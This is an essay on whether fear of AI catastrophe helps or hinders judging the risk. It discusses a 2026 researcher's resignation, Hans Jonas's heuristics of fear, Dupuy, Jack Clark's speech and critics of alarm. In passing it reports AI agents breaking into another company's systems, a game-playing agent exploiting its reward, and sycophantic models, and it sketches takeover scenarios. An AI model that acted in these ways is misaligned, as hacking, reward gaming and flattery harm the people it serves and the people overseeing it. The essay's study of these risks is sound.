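# Fear of AI Risk: Guide to Action or Obstacle to Objective Assessment

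## What is in dispute when people argue about fear of AI

Fear of AI risk is alarm at the prospect of artificial intelligence causing severe harm, up to the death of everyone. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and about whether fear helps them judge the danger and respond to it well, and they often conflate the two questions. Critics tell people who warn of catastrophe that fear has clouded their judgement, and many of those people answer that the unafraid have not understood what is coming. Philosophers and psychologists argued over older versions of the second question, including ones about nuclear weapons and the environment, long before AI became a public concern. The question reached many millions of people in September 2026, after a researcher left his job.

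### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked on pre-training, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*).

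The colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that the estimate was his own and not the company's. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. Coxon also distinguished present risk from future risk, telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," in an interview that International Business Times covered in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

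Both men were warning about machines that do not yet exist. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Companies increasingly run them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents have already acted against their developers' wishes, most notoriously in July, when models under test at OpenAI broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Coxon fears a further step, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check the results. The end point could be *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued a few days earlier that an AI could be very dangerous without going that far, since it only has to surpass people at enough things.

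An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never recover control of their affairs. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon in a post reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, which allows for both kinds of outcome.

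Many people took insiders' fear as a warning. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

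The science writer Philip Ball recounted that exchange in Prospect as a symptom of what he called "the current panic", and complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, was ruder and saw "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism" (eschatology is the part of theology about the end of the world). Reed Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued more mildly that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval.

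These critics also worried about AI. Ball listed disinformation, lost jobs, the energy data centres use, and the power that a society infatuated with AI gives to a few companies. He also granted that malicious people could wreak havoc with AI. Much of the September dispute was therefore about which dangers deserve alarm.

On 19 November, as Anthropic made a record stock-market debut, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on models that can build new generations of themselves. He told AFP that highly dangerous systems might exist by the end of 2027, as The Standard reported in *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). By December, there was also alarm about a narrower risk. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* described reports that AI might soon break the encryption on which banks and governments rely, along with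 an open letter in which several technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger methods. The columnist took the encryption story seriously but had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on earth.

### Fear, worry and the belief that a risk is high

Participants in the quarrel used "fear", "worry" and "belief" almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

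*Fear* is an emotion in which a person experiences something as dangerous and feels moved to protect against it. It comes with a bodily state and narrowed attention, and it usually has a definite object. *Worry* is a milder, recurring concern about some future harm. Most surveys measure worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent of American respondents said they were worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. This does not show that three quarters of the public was frightened, because a respondent can truthfully tick "worried" about a bill and think no more of it that day.

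The *belief that a risk is high* is a judgement about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, not an emotion. Hubinger's figure expresses such a belief. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance is roughly 1 per cent a year. Whether a 10 per cent chance counts as high depends on the stakes, since few people would cancel a picnic over a 10 per cent chance of rain.

People can believe a risk is serious without feeling afraid, and they can feel afraid of a risk they believe is small. A surgeon may calmly explain that an operation carries a one-in-ten chance of death, and believe it. The same surgeon may grip the armrest in fear on the flight home, while knowing that the aeroplane is very unlikely to crash.

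Once the two are separate, several of the arguments made in September look weaker. Calling the reaction a panic describes how people feel but has no bearing on Hubinger's estimate. Coxon's report that senior researchers are privately afraid, if accurate, is evidence that they mean what they say. That matters to anyone who suspects a publicity exercise, but sincere people are often wrong. TechCentral.ie's sceptical *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that language models have no minds and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out, but concedes that "people having extreme worries is not a sign of being wrong".

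Ordinary speech makes it hard to separate fear from prediction. Someone who says "I'm afraid it will rain" is making a forecast. In *AI #195*, a November newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI capabilities were "advancing scary fast" and that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but he added that they might not. A reader who notices only the word "scary" will think he made a more confident prediction than he did.

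### Three questions in one quarrel

One dispute is whether people's fear of AI rises and falls with the danger. If it does, their fear is evidence of how large the danger is, but if it depends mostly on vivid stories, repetition or the mood of a crowd, it is weak evidence.

The September episode shows how hard this is to tell from the outside. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike had published a very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg, who assembled these figures, doubts that the argument had changed much. He offers two other explanations. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the spring, so the audience was already hostile to the industry. There may also have been an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and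 Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

His account leaves room for a third explanation, that people were responding to new evidence. Between February and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI tools had carried out hacks, which may be why someone who dismissed Sharma listened to Coxon. View counts cannot show whether this happened, and they measure attention rather than fear.

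**Does fear lead to safer action?** An accurate fear can still make matters worse if frightened people fail to act or choose the wrong remedy. This episode offers evidence on both sides. Alarm about AI motivated several attempts to slow its development or add controls. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let Congress order dangerous models switched off. Coxon raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

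But Coxon also objected to people using an excessive fear of OpenAI and of China to justify moving faster, in an interview with Axios that Mint summarised in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and for that reason believe they must get there first, because nobody else will act responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was concerned about what the pressure would do later. If he is right, people at the same company can fear both the technology and a rival, and these fears can lead to opposite decisions.

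Another worry is that fear leads to hasty regulation. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", Michael Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, suitably modified, can deal with the threats from AI, and that comprehensive new rules wrongly treat a tool with many separate uses as a single technology. Ball quotes a related argument from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" give up the hard work of governing the systems already in use. Both objections are about how alarmed people act, and they could hold even if the long-run danger were real.

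**What would an objective assessment look like?** Taking the emotion out, as the title of the December column suggests, would be a modest gain at best. Whether Hubinger was frightened or calm, a reader would still need to know what supports the number in his sentence. Nobody can calculate a rate from past extinctions by AI, so any figure rests on argument, analogy and judgement.

A second answer is to trust the people with the most relevant knowledge, but the two sides disagree about who they are. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, described the prevailing assumption in September as being that the people making the technology must know best. Ball argued the reverse, saying that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in it makes people less reliable as commentators. The linguist Emily Bender has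 asked for many different kinds of expertise. Even the sceptical columnist in December felt obliged to add, after setting out his doubts, that he does not work in AI.

Polling more experts helps only somewhat. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that opposes building superintelligence with current methods, cited a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. He said the median view was "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if development continues. The survey is good evidence that the concern extends well beyond one company, but much weaker evidence that the chance is 10 per cent, because researchers may share blind spots. Some of the best-known researchers also disagree outright. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown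 and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. He and Scher would still disagree even if neither of them were afraid.

Answers to these questions can combine in almost any way, so asking only whether fear of AI is good or bad hides mixed positions. Someone might think that frightened people exaggerate the danger from AI and still welcome the safety testing their alarm has brought about. Coxon's view is nearly the opposite. He thinks the fear inside Anthropic is well founded but is helping to drive a reckless race.

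Three general positions recur in writing by philosophers, psychologists and people in the AI debate. The first is that fear is a guide, because people who vividly imagine a terrible future learn what they stand to lose and find the will to protect it. The second is that fear is an obstacle, because frightened people misjudge probabilities, overlook less dramatic harms and accept bad remedies. The third is that fear is a good reason to start an inquiry, but the conclusion should depend on the evidence.

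## The case for fear as a guide

People who defend fear as a guide argue that someone who feels nothing about a distant catastrophe will not work out what it would destroy or do much to prevent it. They do not usually claim that frightened people are better at estimating probabilities.

The most developed version of this argument predates the current worry about AI. Hans Jonas made it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984 (the Spanish translation is *Principio de la responsabilidad*). Jonas, a German Jewish philosopher, left Germany when the Nazis took power, fought against them in the British army, and learned after the war that they had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. His method, which he called the *heuristics of fear*, is to imagine a feared outcome in order to discover what people must protect.

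### Why Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine the worst

Jonas started from a mismatch between what people can do and what they can foresee. Moral philosophers could once ignore the distant future because few actions affected it. He argued that modern technology had changed this, since its effects accumulate, spread across the planet and are often irreversible. Judging such actions requires long-range forecasts, which require more science than the technology does. An engineer only has to know that a device will work in the near term, while a forecaster would have to know how it will affect all of society and the biosphere, how people will respond, and what others will invent later. Nobody can fully predict an invention without already having made it, so he thought this knowledge would only ever be available in hindsight.

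He next argued that people recognise an evil much more easily than a good, because an evil is hard to ignore while a good can go unnoticed for years. He doubted that anyone had ever praised health without having at least seen illness. Moral philosophers should therefore consult people's fears before their wishes to learn what people value. He described fear as an extremely useful first word in the search for the good, though surely not the last, and he accepted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear.

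If people learn what matters by living through evils, they cannot learn it from an evil that lies in the future and may resemble nothing in the past. Jonas proposed that an imagined evil should stand in for the experienced one. People do not imagine such evils automatically, so they have to do it deliberately, and he called this the first duty of an ethics for the future.

Some of his own examples show how the exercise works. He asked whether it would be right to drug schoolchildren so that they want to study, to calm aggressive people by electronically pacifying parts of their brains, or to produce happiness by stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. A reader who recoils may discover that she cares about people running their own lives, and not only about good marks, peace and pleasure. He also recommended serious science fiction, such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A scenario only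 has to be possible to serve this purpose, so Huxley's readers can learn something about the value of freedom even if his drugged, contented society never exists.

### How this fear differs from panic

Someone can picture a catastrophe in detail and remain unmoved. Nobody has to be taught the fear of violent death, on which Thomas Hobbes built his political philosophy, but the fate of people not yet born threatens neither the person imagining it nor anyone she loves. Jonas therefore added a second duty, to cultivate a readiness to feel something about what happens to future people. He recommended a fear that people bring about in themselves, as distinct from fear that is "pathological" in Kant's sense, which simply comes over someone.

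This duty looks like an order to feel something, and people usually cannot feel things on command. Magnus Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, limits the duty to what people can control, which is where they direct their imagination. His example is a driver who once narrowly avoided a crash. When she approaches the same junction again, she can deliberately recall the near miss and imagine how it might have ended, and so drive more carefully.

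Panic tends to have the opposite effect. Ferguson also gives the example of a scuba diver whose panic makes it harder to reach the surface safely. The driver's fear, by contrast, leaves her able to think. Ferguson cites Aristotle in support, who held that fear makes a distant danger seem close and also makes people inclined to deliberate.

Campaigners do not always distinguish fear from panic. Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019, "I want you to panic," and then asked her audience to act as they would in a crisis. Ferguson interprets demands like hers as calls to imagine the danger and reconsider one's feelings about it. That is a charitable reading of the word "panic", and people who try to frighten themselves a little may not be able to stop there.

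Ferguson also has doubts about the duty itself. People may come to care about future generations through argument alone, and Jonas never tested his psychological claim that only strong feeling can move them. He also didn't explain who should be afraid, or how much. Ferguson asks whether children should fear a slow apocalypse, and at what age. With AI, fear is far more useful to an executive who can stop a training run than to a teenager who can't act on it.

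### Why the bad forecast takes priority

Imagining a possible disaster may show people what they value, but it does not tell a government what to do. Jonas thought the step to politics was the weakest part of his system. If a disaster is only possible, so are other outcomes, and people can choose whichever forecast suits their interests. They can also say that too little is known to justify giving up a sure benefit, and that there will be time to correct mistakes later. Jonas therefore proposed a rule that when an action could have apocalyptic consequences, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

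He gave three reasons:

- **There are many ways to fail.** Success is like hitting a target, one outcome among countless misses. People can afford to miss often in small matters, but not where a single miss is irreversible and affects the whole of humanity. Evolution makes innumerable errors, but each is small and none puts everything at risk. Modern technology compresses those small steps into a few enormous ones.
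- **Later corrections get harder.** Once a technology is under way it gathers a momentum that carries people past their original plans. They are free to take the first step, he wrote, but become slaves at the second.
- **The loss would include the ability to judge.** Humans inherited from evolution their capacity to tell good from bad. Anyone who claims to be qualified to remake humanity is relying on that capacity, and so has already admitted that the inheritance is worth keeping. He considered its loss infinite, and thought no finite gain could justify risking it.

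These reasons differ in strength. The first relies on the number of ways to miss a target, which does not determine how likely a miss is, since a good archer hits a small target most of the time. The second describes a tendency that people have sometimes overcome, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The third depends on treating one loss as infinite, and people dispute the arithmetic behind that kind of precaution. The point about irreversibility is the easiest to defend, because people can learn from an error only if they survive it.

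Jonas then asked what people may put at risk. A ban on every gamble with other people's interests would make life impossible, since every action carries some risk to others. He allowed that a statesman may stake his nation's existence, but only to prevent a supreme evil and never to win a supreme good, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. He thought most technological progress fails this test, since it aims to improve a condition that is already bearable. On this view, an AI company could not justify a risk of extinction by promising to cure diseases or make everyone rich.

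He ruled out one stake altogether. In the English edition, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he forbade anyone to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". A leader who loses his country can assume that humanity will continue and that his people would have agreed to the risk, but nobody can assume that future generations would agree to never existing. The word "essence" extends the ban to futures in which people survive in some degraded form, so the ban covers roughly the same outcomes as the modern idea of existential risk.

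### Anders and Dupuy on failing to imagine and failing to believe

The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) had already tried to explain why people need to make such an effort. In a 1956 book, usually translated as *The Outdatedness of Human Beings*, he described a *Promethean gap* between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He named it after Prometheus, the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity. Anders thought modern people make things whose effects they cannot imagine, whereas utopians imagine things they cannot make.

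Anders's main example was the atomic bomb. An airman can help kill a hundred thousand people by doing a routine job competently, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand deaths or grieve for each of them. He exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who took part in the Hiroshima mission, and told him his task was to widen his "moral fantasy" until he could grasp what he had done. Anders also deliberately exaggerated in his writing, because he thought measured language would leave readers as blind as before.

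If Anders was right, people who feel calm about a very large danger may have failed to take it in. That weakens the common assumption that the calmer person in an argument is seeing more clearly. But nobody can picture eight billion deaths from an asteroid that is going to miss, so the difficulty of imagining a disaster is not evidence that it is coming.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who drew on both men, thought disbelief was the deeper problem. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people may have all the information they need about a coming catastrophe and still not believe it will happen, in which case more research would not help them. He proposed *enlightened doomsaying*, in which people treat the catastrophe as fated in order to avert it.

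This leads to a paradox. Suppose a prophet announces that a flood will destroy the city next year. The citizens believe her and build a dam, which saves the city and makes her prophecy false. If they had realised that their response would make it false, they would have had no reason to believe it, and so no reason to build the dam. Similarly, in the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, and Jonah is furious when God spares them.

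Jonas had already written in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it. He thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. A simpler way to keep a successful warning from becoming false is to make it conditional. "Unless you build a dam, the city will flood" remains true after the dam is built. Dupuy thought conditional warnings were too weak, because people treat the flood as one possibility among many and carry on as before.

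His own answer relies on two ways of thinking about time. People ordinarily picture the future as a set of branches they choose from. In what he called *projected time*, they treat the future as being as fixed as the past, while knowing that their own actions help to produce it. A future can be fixed in this sense only if expecting it leads people to act in ways that bring it about. A catastrophe that everyone foresees and then prevents fails this test. A perfectly safe future may fail it too, since people who are certain of safety take no precautions.

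Dupuy's solution was to leave room for an accident. The catastrophe is part of the fated future, but whether it happens is slightly indeterminate. People need an image of the future repellent and credible enough to make them prevent it, barring an accident. He had nuclear deterrence in mind. If deterrence were certain to work, nuclear war would not be a real prospect and would frighten nobody. Leaders hold back because the missiles might be launched even though no one wants them to be.

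A small calculation shows how strongly people would have to react for this to work. The calculation is not Dupuy's, and he denied that the leftover chance was an ordinary probability. Suppose that the risk is 50 per cent if everyone feels sure of safety and 1 per cent if everyone feels sure of doom, and that it falls linearly as people's expectation of doom rises. If everyone believes a forecast of *p*, the actual risk is 0.50 − 0.49*p*. The forecast is then correct only if *p* = 0.50 − 0.49*p*, which gives about 34 per cent. For a forecast of 2 per cent to be both believed and correct, people would have to react to it almost as strongly as they would to certain doom. Vivid imagining might produce that reaction, but psychologists call responding to a small chance as if it were a certainty *probability neglect*, and they usually regard it as a mistake.

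Dupuy's approach also has a practical problem. When a predicted disaster does not happen, the warning may have worked or it may have been a false alarm, and a doomsayer can always claim that it worked. To tell the difference, someone has to check whether people did anything that would have stopped the harm.

### Jack Clark and the creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent defence of fearing AI in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a talk at a conference in Berkeley. He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade when he turned on the light. In 2025, he said, everyone is that child, but when the light goes on the creatures are real, and they are today's AI systems and the ones that will follow. He said other people want to believe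 that these systems are only clothes on a chair, and that some are spending large sums to spread that belief.

Clark called himself an optimist, partly meaning that he expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thinks. He was also hopeful that people could make it work for them. But he said he was "deeply afraid", for reasons that do not depend on the story about the bedroom.

One is that AI systems may pursue something other than what their makers intended. In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as its reward. Instead of finishing the race, the program learned to circle through a barrel worth a lot of points, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because developers train them on a measure that only roughly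 matches being helpful. He contrasted their habit of agreeing with users with how he treats a friend who has manic episodes. When the friend says he is leaving to work in Antarctica, Clark tells him to sleep on it.

He was also afraid because AI systems had begun to write useful parts of the code for their successors. He said that self-improving AI did not yet exist, but asked where things would be in one or two years. He was also troubled by signs of *situational awareness* in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes behaved as though it was aware of being a tool. When he published the speech, he added that his argument did not depend on whether such systems are conscious. The behaviour worried him because nobody could fully explain or predict what produced it.

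Clark's remedy was for people to tell AI companies what they were anxious about and then force them to release the relevant information. He wanted people who feared for their jobs to demand economic data, and those worried about children's mental health to make companies monitor for harm and share the results. He also wanted people to demand details about systems that do not act as intended. He thought experts should spend less time on their own theories of disaster and more time listening. A schoolteacher in his wife's family had told him about a nightmare in which she was stuck behind a robot car, screaming and honking, unable to do anything. Clark bet that many people were now having dreams about AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed the speech as fear-mongering designed to win favourable regulation.

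The bedroom story makes a weaker case than the reasons that follow it. As a child, Clark did not know what was on the chair until he turned on the light, but he told his audience in advance what they would see. The story therefore cannot help anyone decide whether the creature is real, which is the question that divides him from his critics. He also said that people who think the creature is not real are "guaranteed to lose", but that follows only if it is real.

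The speech is inconsistent about whether the light is on. Near the start it is on, and people are looking at real creatures. A few minutes later the pile of clothes begins to move, and the speaker is staring at it "in the dark", certain that it is coming alive. A frightened child would say the same about a real pile of clothes. By the end the light is on again, and the audience must demand that it stay on.

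The story leaves out the possibility that the danger in the room is faulty wiring, which is not a creature but can still burn the house down. Clark's boat example fits this possibility well, since the program had no ill will and no idea what a race was, and so does his remark that consciousness is irrelevant. A sceptic who thinks talk of creatures is silly could still accept his examples and support his demand for transparency. The later evidence that AI can act dangerously, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, came from investigators examining what agents had done, and it would be just as worrying if the agents were mere machines.

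### Using Jonas to defend a halt

Clark wanted disclosure, but others have drawn a much stronger conclusion from similar fears. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and by June more than 30,000 people had signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with limits on computing power, tracking of the specialised chips, and air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. He argued that making such systems safe might take thirty years, and that a failed first attempt would leave no one alive to learn from it.

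The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Monegalha Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, uses Jonas to argue that Yudkowsky is right, though he says he is not competent to judge the technical claims. He argues that the two sides are not in symmetrical positions, although people often contrast "technophobes" with "technophiles" as if they were. He prefers to divide them into critics, who want limits on technology, and dogmatists, who accept its unlimited growth. Like Jonas, he distinguishes the fear he recommends from the kind that paralyses people.

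Henriques ends by weighing two possible mistakes. If the critics are right and development continues, "you and your children die" and later generations never exist. If the believers in technology are right and the world stops anyway, the only loss is a pause in development and in competition between companies. He concludes that even the possibility of extinction is reason enough to stop, but he doubts that anyone will, given the rivalry between firms and between the United States and China.

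Henriques bases his argument on Jonas's but skips a step. Jonas accepted bare possibilities when the aim was to discover what people value. For action, he gave priority only to catastrophes that were serious and sufficiently well founded, and he explicitly excluded mere pessimistic fantasies. Henriques needs some evidence that this danger meets that standard. He mentions an expert survey with a median estimate of 10 per cent, like the one Scher cited, but his conclusion does not rely on it.

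The wager's other assumption, that a halt would do little harm, is even weaker. If AI would have helped to find new medicines, some people would die waiting for them. Enforcement could also be dangerous, because an air strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Henriques reports Yudkowsky's proposal for air strikes but leaves them out when he adds up the harms of a halt.

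### Choosing between rival dooms

That example points to the main objection to any rule of heeding imagined doom, which is that people can imagine disasters on every side of a decision. Someone who pictures AI killing everyone will want to halt its development. Someone else pictures a dictatorship that builds superintelligence first and can never be overthrown, and wants her own country to hurry. A third person pictures a world government that has to watch every computer to enforce the halt. All three can follow the heuristics of fear conscientiously and become more frightened, and they will still disagree. Coxon complains that Anthropic's staff race because they fear what a less responsible company would do, which suggests that the problem arises in practice. Cass Sunstein has raised a similar objection to precaution in general, because every option carries some risk.

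Some readers of Jonas have accused him of being willing to accept authoritarian government to save the environment. In *La sabiduría del temor*, Alberto Coronel Tarancón (2023) addresses the related problem that the measures needed to prevent ecological collapse may be politically intolerable. He suggests that a realistic picture of the catastrophe can make people accept preventive measures as the lesser evil. He also sees the danger in this, and distinguishes a paranoid fear that encourages authoritarianism from a rational, preventive fear based on scientific knowledge.

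The best reply to the objection starts from this distinction. Jonas wanted a science of long-range forecasting, a "comparative futurology", to supply the scenarios, and he never told people to act on whichever story frightened them most. He required that a threat be well founded, which rules out many rival predictions of disaster before anyone has to choose between them. Anyone who appeals to fear of the dictator would have to give reasons to think that he could get there first and that his power would last.

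He also ranked dangers by what people stood to lose, which settles some of the remaining cases. Under his ranking, no leader may endanger humanity to save a nation, so fear of losing a race to a foreign rival could not justify a real risk of human extinction. The delayed medicines would count as a serious loss, but humanity could recover from it.

His own practice supports this. Writing during the Cold War, he considered the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet a greater threat than nuclear war, as Ferguson notes. Nuclear war was surely easier to picture, but he reasoned that it was avoidable, while environmental ruin followed from the way industrial societies normally operate. Whether or not he was right, he was comparing causes and likelihoods rather than how horrifying each would be.

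The reply fails when both predictions of doom are well founded and both disasters could end humanity. Suppose one person believes that a careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does, and another believes that any company's attempt would probably be fatal. They fear the same outcome, and imagining it further will not show either of them which policy makes it less likely. They would have to find out how much safer the careful company is and whether a halt could be enforced.

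## The case against fear as a guide

Imagining a catastrophe does not show how likely it is, and the defenders of fear mostly admit this. Their critics think that imagining catastrophes also does harm. In their view, people focus on whichever danger makes the best story and stop checking the arguments for it. People may then give up on the future, or support policies they would reject in a calmer mood.

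### Tigers, mole-rats and Skynet

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps near, but they suspect that many people worry about it too much because it has *charisma*. The sociologist Max Weber used this word for a quality that sets a person apart and leads others to treat him as having superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers. Agar and Vilaça extend it to threats. Conservationists already use the word in a similar way to explain why the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Among extinction threats, Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, is like the tiger. Climate change is more like the mole-rat, because to people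 in rich countries it mostly means bad weather and bumpy flights to exotic holidays.

This matters mainly if people's capacity for worry is limited, as Agar and Vilaça suspect. They rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. They apply it to humanity as a whole as well as to each person. A scientist working on a cancer treatment, for example, can leave climate change to other people, but only if enough of them work on it.

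Experiments are the proper test of the hypothesis that each person has a limited supply of worry, but one survey gives some reason to doubt it. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, questioned 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. People more concerned about global problems also tended to be more concerned about their own lives (a correlation of 0.49). The survey compared different people, so each person's supply of worry could still be limited, but some people evidently have a larger supply than others.

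To work out when a rise in worry is justified, Agar and Vilaça distinguish *intrinsic* causes, which are fresh evidence about the threat, from *extrinsic* causes, which are anything else. One of their examples is the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus spreads through humanity. According to *Scientific American*, no species in the relevant group of fungi invades fish, amphibians or mammals. The series was therefore an extrinsic cause of worry, whereas a scientific paper that documented infections in mice would be an intrinsic one.

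Agar and Vilaça conjecture that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic cause for "worrying a bit more" about superintelligence, and that extrinsic causes such as films explain some of the remaining worry. Polling suggests that films alone cannot explain much of the rise. According to YouGov figures in New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. The *Terminator* film they discuss came out in 1991, while OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT is therefore a more likely cause of a jump in a single year, although alarmed press coverage could have raised worry without adding any evidence.

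Agar and Vilaça decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, but they can't show that people worry too much without knowing how much worry is warranted. They allow that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a sudden ice age, may have brought public concern about the climate closer to the right level, even though climate scientists don't take its plot seriously. The *Terminator* films could have done the same for concern about AI. Agar and Vilaça's finding of excess worry therefore holds only if the danger is smaller than people's present worry implies.

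Their definition of an intrinsic cause is also too narrow. Suppose someone reads for the first time that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources and remove obstacles. If this argument convinces her, she will worry more, even though she has no new evidence. Under their definition, the argument is an extrinsic cause, like a film. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe extrinsic factors as influences with no direct bearing on how probable the danger is. That definition is better, because a good argument can bear directly on that probability.

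### Which later events count as evidence

Several events since Agar and Vilaça published in March 2025 are intrinsic causes by their own test. To show how far language models were from Skynet, they pointed out that America's nuclear launch codes are very unlikely to appear on Reddit, Wikipedia or any other page in the training data. That is less reassuring once models can break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, because such a model could steal a secret that was not in its training data. Like the infected mice, the break-in shows that a barrier can fail in a small case, but not that the large disaster will follow.

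Coxon's resignation is harder to classify, because an insider's testimony is evidence only to people who have reason to trust him. New evidence can also reduce worry. Agar and Vilaça mention Halley's Comet, which frightened people in 1910 because of its tail but caused much less alarm when it returned in 1986. A reliable way to check an AI system's goals might similarly reduce worry about AI.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, sets a higher standard of evidence. It notes that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and argues that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to keep people alive. A superintelligence could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each large step towards such an economy would be a checkpoint at which people could see the risk growing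 and intervene. Another checkpoint would come if governments began to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face falls far short of even the first checkpoint.

The checkpoints are useful because they let sceptics know in advance what should change their minds. But a system might not protect what it depends on. OpenAI's boat-racing program, for example, kept scoring points while its boat crashed and caught fire. A checkpoint also helps only if people stop when they reach it, and Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is that people who understand the stakes are racing anyway.

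Agar and Vilaça propose a remedy they call *imagination insurance*. A travel insurer lists everything that could go wrong with a holiday, from lost luggage to kidnapping, before setting prices. Similarly, they want humanity to list possible causes of extinction before deciding how much to worry about each, with help from people whose stories Hollywood has not told. Agar recalls visiting Tonga in 2019, where people asked to think about their future did so in a way entirely unfamiliar to him.

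This proposal is easy to carry out, and it would suit Jonas, who also wanted people to imagine more. But a longer list might make people more frightened overall, even if it corrected their obsession with Skynet. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the more ways people can imagine things going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will.

### What academic papers take for granted

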